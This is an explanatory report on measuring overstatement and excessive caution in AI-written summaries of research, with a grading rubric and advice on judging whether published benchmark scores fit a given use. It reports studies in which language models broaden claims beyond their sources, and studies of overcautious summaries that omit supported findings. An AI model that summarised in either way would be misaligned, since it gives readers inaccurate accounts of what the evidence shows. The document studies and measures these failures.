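In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far papers go beyond their own evidence. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models picked out the passages, tables and figures relevant to each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim with and without the peer reviewers' comments, and their scores were slightly stricter on average when the comments were included.

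The researchers wrote several versions of one claim about how a model's internal representations of sentences move during training, all based on the same evidence. The version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the evidence consisted of measurements and plots. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described the movement as one of several influences scored 0.1. A chatbot summary that faithfully copied the first version would match the abstract even though it overstated the results.

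Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect). That is a small check for a dataset this size, and scores based on machine-learning papers may not apply to traffic reports. James and colleagues intend a high score to prompt a person to look more closely.

### The evidence from 2025

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied overstatement in AI summaries by comparing each summary with the wording of its source. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles, and looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim.

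- It can drop the quantity or the group. One paper reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", a generic.
- It can move from the past tense to the present, as when "coffee did not result in more irregular heartbeats" becomes "coffee does not increase irregular heartbeats".
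- It can turn a description into advice, as when "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

Across all the models, a summary had about twice the odds of containing a broad claim as the abstract it summarised. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals, but those from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

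Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and human summaries of the same 100 medical articles. Specialists wrote the human summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, and GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced the AI summaries. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Odds are easy to mistake for shares. If 20% of the expert summaries contained a broad claim, the odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries contained one, which is less than three times the experts' share. The paper's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely", so a summary could repeat the paper's wording and still mislead readers.

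Adding an instruction to the prompt not to introduce inaccuracies raised the overall odds of a broad claim by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). The table shows the share of summaries with a broad claim for the six models that received both prompts, on 100 medical abstracts. 20% of the abstracts themselves contained a broad claim.

| Model | Simple request | Request that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
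| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, and DeepSeek got far worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. An evaluator should therefore test the exact prompt on the exact model rather than assume that a sensible-sounding instruction helps.

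### Is the present tense an overstatement?

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the original claims or the broader ones were justified. They argue that somebody who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the original's scope, because the original authors may have had reasons for limiting their claims. They also accept that a broad claim can be warranted and can help the public understand what a result means for them.

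In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the blogger Grawitch objects that the study therefore measures how closely a summary follows a text, and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually restrained, so almost any rewording will look broader. Readers also expect some interpretation in a summary. He points out that scientists generalise more freely in their own discussion sections, especially in the social sciences.

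His last point seems to conflict with Thelwall's finding that discussions are often more cautious than abstracts. Both could be right, since researchers may hedge their main result in the discussion and then speculate about what it would mean. Grawitch's complaint about abstracts also applies less to the full articles, where the models' summaries had 6.72 times the odds of containing a broad claim as the articles did.

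The dispute about tense greatly affects the numbers. For the older models, the paper breaks down the summaries that broadened a claim when the original had no broad claims. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of these summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This makes sense if every generic claim and every piece of advice was also in the present tense, but it means a reader who considers the change of tense harmless can't tell from the headline figures how many serious overstatements remain.

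A change of tense can be harmless or serious, depending on the rest of the sentence. The present tense in "The trial shows that average waits fall in August" turns one summer's result into a rule. "The engineers report a 12% fall" is also in the present tense but overstates nothing. Graders should check whether the sentence covers more people, places or times than the evidence does, and should not fail a summary because of its tense alone.

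The comparison with experts has limits too. Specialists write *NEJM Journal Watch* for other specialists, and a university press office might exaggerate more than they do. The models are also old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't reliably get the same broad claims, though he calls this an anecdotal check on a single article.

### The position in October 2026

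Newer models still overstate, at least when they combine many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some evidence behind it but is more decisive than the cited documents support. Their procedure, SmoothScore, has five steps.

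1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight of them, along with any hedges and conditions in nearby sentences.
2. For each conclusion, it goes through every cited document twice. The first pass collects quotations that support the conclusion, and the second collects quotations that limit or contradict it.
3. It lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
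4. It files each quotation under an aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point ends up side by side.
5. A stronger model scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful. A score of 1 means that no repair is necessary and 2 that a caveat is missing. At 3, somebody must change the claim's scope, certainty, comparison or cause. At 4 the conclusion needs substantial narrowing or rebalancing, and at 5 it needs replacing.

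Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement. They tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. In every combination of system and benchmark, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more. The table gives the results for the largest benchmark, which has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
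| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Part of the explanation may be that the systems often cite pages they haven't opened, so they can miss limitations stated in the middle of a paper. On this benchmark, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise worked from short extracts in the search results. Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for 2%, although the researchers couldn't see how much text its search tool had already given it.

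The researchers then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. In some versions, they gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited and turned off web search. In some, they added calibration instructions, telling the model that readers would rely on the report to learn what the evidence did and didn't establish. They asked it to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, use conclusive language only with clear support, and say when the sources didn't support a conclusion.

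| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

For both models, combining the two changes reduced overstatement by more than the sum of their separate reductions. This is plausible, since a model can't report a limitation that is missing from its input, and may omit one that is there unless the instructions ask for it. The improved reports were 30–40% longer than the originals, which may not suit busy readers.

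These instructions worked better than the ban on inaccuracies did in the 2025 study, perhaps because they describe the errors to avoid. The models and the task also differed, so nobody has shown that the wording was the reason.

Even a 12% overstatement rate per conclusion may be too high for the finance director. Each report contained about six conclusions. If each conclusion had an independent 12% chance of being overstated, 54% of reports would contain at least one overstatement, compared with her limit of 2 in 100. Summarising a single report is easier than combining ten or more sources, so the department's chatbot may do better, but it would have to do much better to meet her limit.

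### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions from three of the systems by hand, without knowing which system had written each one. GPT-5, which assigned the final scores, came within one point of the first rater's score on 93% of the conclusions. It matched that score exactly on 56%, about as often as the second rater did (58%). But the first rater confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more. The exact percentages in the tables are therefore uncertain and depend a good deal on the choice of grader.

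| Average score from | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human rater | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

Every grader put the three systems in the same order, so the ranking looks reliable. The sizes of the gaps look unreliable because they varied between graders. GPT-5 gave Luna, which comes from the same company, a higher score than the human rater did, and gave the other two lower scores. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research was 0.75 points in the human's scores and 1.33 in GPT-5's.

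The study has no human-written reports for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done better. The final grader had to treat the quotations as the only evidence. This means SmoothScore can detect when a system goes beyond its documents, but it will miss an exaggeration in the documents unless another quotation reveals it. The scale also excludes coverage by design, so a report could score well by saying very little.

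### Too much caution

A third summary of the traffic report might read, "The trial was small and its results are uncertain. Further research is needed." This doesn't overstate the evidence, but it is useless to the director. It leaves out the fact that waits fell, so she could turn down a worthwhile second trial.

Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) studied this problem in *CalBrief*, a small pilot study published in June. They collected 16 sets of scientific papers and 96 conclusions drawn from them. Human reviewers confirmed a label of "moderate" for the 61 conclusions that the papers directly supported and "weak" for the 35 whose support was partial, indirect or narrow. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash) then labelled the same conclusions.

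The models' average score fell from 0.530 when they could choose only between "moderate" and "weak" to 0.223 when they could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". The score is a macro-F1, which measures how well a model identifies the cases belonging to each label and averages the results for the two labels. A perfect score is 1.

The fall is partly an effect of the scoring, so the fall alone doesn't show that the extra options made the models far too timid. The human labels were still only "moderate" and "weak", so "uncertain" counted as wrong however sensible it was. Suppose a model correctly labels six conclusions "moderate" and four "weak", which earns a score of 1. If it gets the extra options and calls the four weak conclusions "uncertain", it still separates the stronger conclusions from the weaker ones just as well, but it scores 1 for "moderate" and 0 for "weak", an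 average of 0.5.

Fu and colleagues checked this by converting "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" into "weak" after the models had answered. Claude's best result rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above its score of 0.555 with two labels. The best converted results for GPT-4o and Gemini were 0.608 and 0.513, slightly below their two-label scores of 0.622 and 0.550. The extra labels seem to have preserved useful information for Claude but did not help the other two models. The conversion still counts excessive caution as an error, because a well-supported conclusion that a model calls "uncertain" becomes "weak".

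The researchers' own pipeline was clearly too cautious. It applied fixed rules to evidence a model had extracted and downgraded 59 of the 61 "moderate" conclusions. The rules penalised a conclusion when the papers lacked evidence from real-world use or outside validation, even if the conclusion was about neither. Fu and colleagues point out that "a claim can be bounded without being unsupported". For example, the conclusion "Average waits fell by 12% at eight junctions during the trial" is fully supported, although the trial can't show what would happen at other junctions.

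The study is too small to estimate how common excessive caution is, and two people independently labelled the strength of only 12 of the conclusions. Its main lesson for a specification is that if graders may answer "can't tell", the department must decide in advance how to count that answer.

### A rubric for the report summaries

The department's graders could work through the following steps.

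1. Before seeing any summary, a grader who has read the whole report writes down each key finding in the strongest form its evidence allows. The finance director marks the required ones.
2. The grader splits the summary into separate claims and asks five questions about each. Does it assert a cause that the evidence doesn't establish? Does it cover more people, places or times? Is it more certain? Does it make the effect sound larger? Does it give advice that the evidence can't justify?
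3. The grader scores each claim by the smallest repair it needs, using the table below, and notes whether it is too strong or too weak.
4. If a claim is too strong, the grader records whether the exaggeration came from the chatbot or was already in the report.
5. The summary fails if any claim scores 3 or more in either direction, or if a required finding is missing. Graders rank the summaries that pass by how many of the other findings they cover.

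| Score | Smallest repair | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | – |
| 2 | Add a detail or caveat | "Average waits at the trial junctions fell by 12%, cause unknown" (two junctions got slower) | "Average waits at the trial junctions fell" (by 12%) |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty, size or cause | "The software cut average waits at the trial junctions by 12%" | "Average waits at the trial junctions may have fallen" |
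| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion | "The software improves traffic for everyone" | "The trial had mixed results" |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | "The trial proved that the software will work across the city" | "The trial found no change in waiting times" |

The "too strong" side follows the repair levels in SmoothScore, and the "too weak" side applies the same idea to excessive caution. A score of 2 doesn't fail a summary, because a 100-word summary has to leave out some caveats. But the two slower junctions are a required finding, so a summary that omits them fails anyway.

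Some evidence supports asking separate questions before giving a verdict. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether news summaries in eight languages were faithful to their articles. Weighting faithful and unfaithful summaries equally, one model averaged 70.1% accuracy when asked for a single verdict and 74.9% when a small program combined its scores on separate criteria. Some of the gain may come from that program, which the researchers had trained on human judgments.

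Under this rubric, summary A fails because three of its claims score 3. Summary B passes. The summary that only called for further research fails because it omits nearly all the required findings.

The fourth step matters when the exaggeration is in the report itself. A summary that repeats it still fails, because it would mislead the director, but the remedy depends on who made the error. If the chatbot added it, the department can change the chatbot's instructions. If the engineers made it, the department should ask them to correct the report, and could also have the chatbot compare the report's headline claims with its methods and results.

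When graders try the rubric on a pilot set, they may disagree about the difference between a score of 2 and a score of 3, which determines whether a summary passes.

### The same report for a specialist or the public

The strongest acceptable wording also depends on how readers interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each participant saw some conclusions as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone.

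Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points broader than laypeople did. Highly educated people from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, though those groups were small. If the same is true of traffic studies, a finance director with a doctorate in economics would read the summary much as a member of the public would.

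Switching to the past tense, a common remedy, didn't bring laypeople's and specialists' interpretations closer. Specialists took it as a sign that the result applied mainly to the people studied, while laypeople still read it broadly. The gap grew to about 0.8 points between laypeople and psychologists, and about 0.7 between laypeople and biomedical researchers. An engineer may therefore read "Waiting times fell by 12%" as a statement about eight junctions, while a resident takes it to apply to her own street.

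Hedges also need care. Of the 345 people who chose a wording for a typical result, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 12% preferred "might", which several participants called too vague to be informative. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers. The participants saw single sentences without context, so these differences might be smaller in a full summary, and nobody has tested the wording on traffic reports.

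Following Spärck Jones's advice to start from the summary's purpose, the department could adapt the specification for each reader like this.

| Reader | Wording of the main result | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic engineer | "Mean delay fell by 12% (eight sites, before-and-after, no controls)" | Add the figures for each junction and the statistical uncertainty |
| Finance director | "Average waits fell by 12% at eight junctions, but the engineers can't tell whether the software caused this" | Add the cost, and what a second trial would settle |
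| Public | "Waits fell by 12% on average at the eight junctions in the trial. The trial doesn't show whether the software was the reason, or whether waits would fall at other junctions" | Explain why the school holidays matter, and leave out the technical terms |

The engineer's version is the shortest because an engineer will understand what "no controls" implies. Specialist graders may be too lenient with the public version, because they will mentally add limits that ordinary readers won't. The department should also give the summary to residents and ask whether the trial showed that the software would shorten waits on their street. If many of them answer yes, the wording should be revised again, even if every grader has passed it.

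## Deciding whether an existing score applies to your use

Few organisations can repeat all this testing for every model on the market, so most start with scores published by others. Each score measures how well a model met the testers' criteria on the task and inputs they chose. The buyer has to judge whether differences between the test and their own use could change their decision.

### Matching a score to a use

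Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, proposes asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. People often cite GPQA scores as proof of broad reasoning ability.

A buyer can extend these questions into four steps.

1. State the claim that the decision needs, including the limit from the task specification.
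2. Compare the tested task, inputs, users, system version and success criteria with the intended ones. Benchmark names can mislead, so it is best to read some of the test items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a search tool that finds items in many benchmarks that match a use the buyer describes.
3. Mark each difference. It is harmless if there is good reason to think it wouldn't change the decision, and fatal if the score couldn't support the claim even if everything else matched. Otherwise it is unknown.
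4. Act on the marks. After a fatal difference, the buyer needs another score or a weaker claim. An unknown difference calls for a small test of that difference. If every difference is harmless, the buyer can rely on the score.

The direction of a difference matters too. If the testers used worse scans than the department's, a good score is still reassuring, but a bad one is hard to interpret.

### A score for occupational work

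OpenAI's GDPval falls between benchmarks of general ability and a test of one particular job. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of those tasks. The original scores compare models' work with that of professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, with a win rate of 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

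The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, in which models work as agents with a web browser and a command line. It compares the models' work in pairs, without showing which model produced what, and turns the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

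1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A nine-point lead means an expected win rate of only 51%. Each rating also has a margin of error of about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best.

Suppose the head of communications sees this table and wants to run her chatbot on Claude Opus 5.5. She needs to establish that, with the prompts officers actually use, at most 5 in 100 of the chatbot's summaries will contain a claim stronger than the report's.

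| | GDPval-AA v2.1 | The department | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work from 44 occupations, such as drawing a band's stage plan | One-paragraph summaries of trial reports | Unknown |
| Inputs | A detailed brief, with reference files | "Summarise this" and pasted text with scrambled tables | Unknown |
| Users | None, since the agent works alone | Busy officers, and readers who never see the report | Unknown |
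| Web access | Yes | No | Harmless, since a summary needs only the report |
| Effort setting | The highest | The chatbot's ordinary setting | Unknown |
| Criterion | Which of two models did better work | No claim stronger than the report's | Fatal |

The last row rules out using this score because an Elo rating only compares models with one another. The models could all overstate half of their reports and still have the same ratings. The effort setting could also matter a good deal, since moving one step down from the maximum lowers Claude Opus 5.5's rating by 30 points and Claude Fable 5.2's by 77.

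The score does support the weaker claim that Claude Opus 5.5 belongs on a shortlist. But the study of research agents in the previous section measured something much closer to what she needs. In that study, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated its conclusions about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't among the top 15 on GDPval-AA. The study also differs from her use in ways whose effects are unknown, because the agents combined many sources and an OpenAI model graded them. She should shortlist both models and test them on her own reports. Sixty summaries without a failure would show a failure rate below 5%, and grading them at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours.

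GDPval also leaves out most of the workflow around a task. The brief for the stage plan is several hundred words long and lists what every musician needs, but a real tour manager might send two lines and answer questions later. Nobody sets up a stage from the finished plan, so the score can't show whether the singers would hear themselves.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

Some researchers doubt that testing a general-purpose model by itself can support decisions about its use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications. Evaluators of a task-specific system know what to measure because its developers trained it for that task. They can limit the test to the inputs the system will receive, and other evaluators can repeat the test on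 the same cases.

A language model learns to predict words, which doesn't give evaluators a specific real-world task to test. They test abstract capabilities such as reasoning instead, but Wang and colleagues call the link between these capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous". Companies that build products on the model then change its behaviour with their own prompts and further training. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on applications and their consequences, and to rely on technical properties such as computing power only in narrow circumstances.

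Their objection applies to the model on its own. Once the department decides that the chatbot will summarise trial reports for its website, evaluators again have a target and a range of inputs, whatever the developers trained the model to do.

The practical objection is that nobody can write a specification for every use. A developer may have millions of users, and many specifications would be out of date before anyone finished the tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Most of that work would be unnecessary if a few broad benchmarks predicted performance on everything else.

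### How far scores move together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this agreement to predict missing scores. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Their program, BenchPress, estimates each missing score from the benchmark's average, the model's average and a correction based on two hidden factors. Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, it predicted the rest with a median error of 3.93 points. In a stricter test on 27 models, it learned only from models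 released earlier, and the median error with five known scores was 4.83 points. Both figures slightly understate the error because they count the known scores as perfect predictions.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on each ability that customers want, and scores rise together because developers are improving all of these abilities at once. Broad scores would predict performance on a buyer's unusual task in the deep world but might not in the contingent one. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the general trend, a weaker pattern remained in which Claude models did well on agentic tasks and worse on vision and mathematics,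 which fits what Anthropic seems to have prioritised.

Some of the agreement also comes from mixing old and new models. Suppose two benchmarks each rank nine models, three from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Both rank every newer model above every older one, but they rank the three models within each year in opposite orders. The rank correlation is still 0.8, even though a buyer choosing among the 2026 models would get opposite rankings from the two benchmarks.

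Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this problem using 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval. Among 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all 12, an index averaging the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores. Release timing and scale alone explained 46%. A typical prediction from the index was still off by almost half a standard deviation, which is probably more than the gaps between the leading models. The index for each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks, so it might do worse on an entirely new kind of work. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same release period.

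These studies predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Evidence about predicting results in use is much scarcer and less encouraging. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 models several commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks in social, pragmatic, temporal or physical reasoning. The benchmarks consistently predicted results on only a few of the eight, and revised versions of the benchmarks did no better. The eight tasks were also tests rather than real work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against outcomes in deployment, and the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues supports this. The medical-advice experiment and the maintainers' reviews of AI code did compare scores with something closer to use, and in both cases performance was much worse than the scores suggested.

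Broad scores are therefore useful for making a shortlist. When two models' scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92% of the time. But a prediction is a poor substitute for testing when a model must meet a strict limit. If BenchPress predicted that 96% of a model's summaries would be free of overstatement and was off by four points, the true rate could be 92%, below the 95% the department requires. BenchPress also couldn't make that prediction until somebody had tested several other models on the same task.

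The argument about cost is strongest for developers, who have to serve every use at once. The department has only a few uses to specify and can test a shortlisted model on one of them in about a week of staff time.

### What published evaluations disclose

A buyer can compare a test with their own use only if the evaluators described the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects evaluation results and flags missing information. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the collection lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

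In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on leading models, published from 2023 to early 2025, for how fully they described the evaluations and their circumstances, such as who carried them out and what access they had. Scores ranged from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. These scores measure disclosure, so a badly run evaluation could still score well.

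| Missing information | How often it was missing | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the output | 95.6% of combinations | A low limit can cut answers short |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | 93.9% of combinations | Answers may vary more in use than in the test |
| The plan and limits for testing an agent | All combinations for agent benchmarks | More time or more steps can raise a score |
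| A result from a second organisation | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark | Nobody else has published a check |
| The evaluators' access and resources | 13 of 20 reports | A short test with little access can miss faults |
| How the evaluators were selected, paid or contracted | 17 of 20 reports | The developer may have influenced the result |
| When the findings expire | 20 of 20 reports | The system may have changed since the test |

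For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and other organisations had reported, the developers disclosed none of the basic settings, while the other organisations disclosed 16.6% of them on average. Comparing scores from more than one organisation is also worthwhile, because in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

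The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or about three of 28 fields. The figure is this low partly because they had matching background cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the missing information may exist in papers that their tool hadn't processed. A buyer who finds a gap should ask the evaluators about it before rejecting the score, and mark the difference as unknown until they reply.

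### What to recheck after deployment

Published evaluations seldom include an expiry date, so the department should set one in the task specification. Staufer and colleagues suggest that results could expire after substantial further training of the model, or after a change in the system's components or in how people use it.

| Change | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Councillors' assistants start using the chatbot themselves | The prompts they type, and whether they check the summaries |
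| Inputs | The engineers adopt a new report template | The failure rate on reports that use it |
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer one | Both models' summaries of the same reports |
| Instructions | Someone adds a 50-word limit | Whether the summaries still include the required caveats |
| Checking | A new colleague takes over the checks | The share of planted errors they catch |

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 69% to 60% on business workflows and by 31% to 27% on tasks using professional documents. But on an earlier version of GDPval-AA, GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. This may be partly because GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

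Some changes happen gradually or without notice, so the department also needs a regular check. It could grade 30 randomly chosen summaries every quarter and investigate if four or more overstate their reports. If the true failure rate were still 5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 6% of quarters. If the rate had risen to 15%, the department would detect the increase 68% of the time in one quarter and about 90% of the time within two.

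### Logs kept for another purpose

Counting complaints, which the department already records, can mislead if it replaces the grading. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using the example of driverless cars. Companies testing such cars in California have had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The state describes these reports as records of each company's activity and doesn't intend them as comparisons between companies. A company that tests on difficult roads may report more disengagements than one with a worse system on easy roads.

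Lin and colleagues identify five mismatches between the data people have and the claim they want to make. All five could affect the department's complaints log.

| Mismatch | Driverless cars | The complaints log |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement is not a direct measure of danger | A complaint may be about style, or about the traffic lights |
| Exposure | Cars that drive more miles have more chances to crash | Pages with more readers attract more complaints |
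| Domain | Companies test on different roads | Last year's reports covered waiting times, and this year's cover pedestrian safety |
| Capture | Companies differ in what they can find out about a crash | Readers who never see the report can't tell that a caveat is missing |
| Governance | The operator has the best data and an interest in the result | The team that runs the chatbot decides what counts as a complaint |

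A change in exposure alone can reverse a conclusion drawn from raw counts. If complaints fall from eight to four in a quarter while page views fall from 40,000 to 10,000, the complaint rate has doubled from two to four per 10,000 views.

Better data can fix some of these problems. Researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison accounted for miles driven, but the result still depends on how well the human benchmarks match Waymo's roads and conditions. The analysis also needed mileage data from the operator, so Lin and colleagues want such studies to disclose their methods and be reproducible where possible.

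Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" as a remedy, in which evaluators state the claim first and then specify the outcome, the exposure, the conditions, how the data arise and who controls them. Nobody has yet tested it in practice. Lin and colleagues still consider ordinary logs valuable for finding faults, and a complaint about one summary is a good reason to reread that summary.

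Evaluators often can't recover information that nobody recorded, so from the first day the department should keep the report, prompt, model version, chatbot's draft and published text for every summary. An evaluator could then grade a random sample of old summaries against their reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them.
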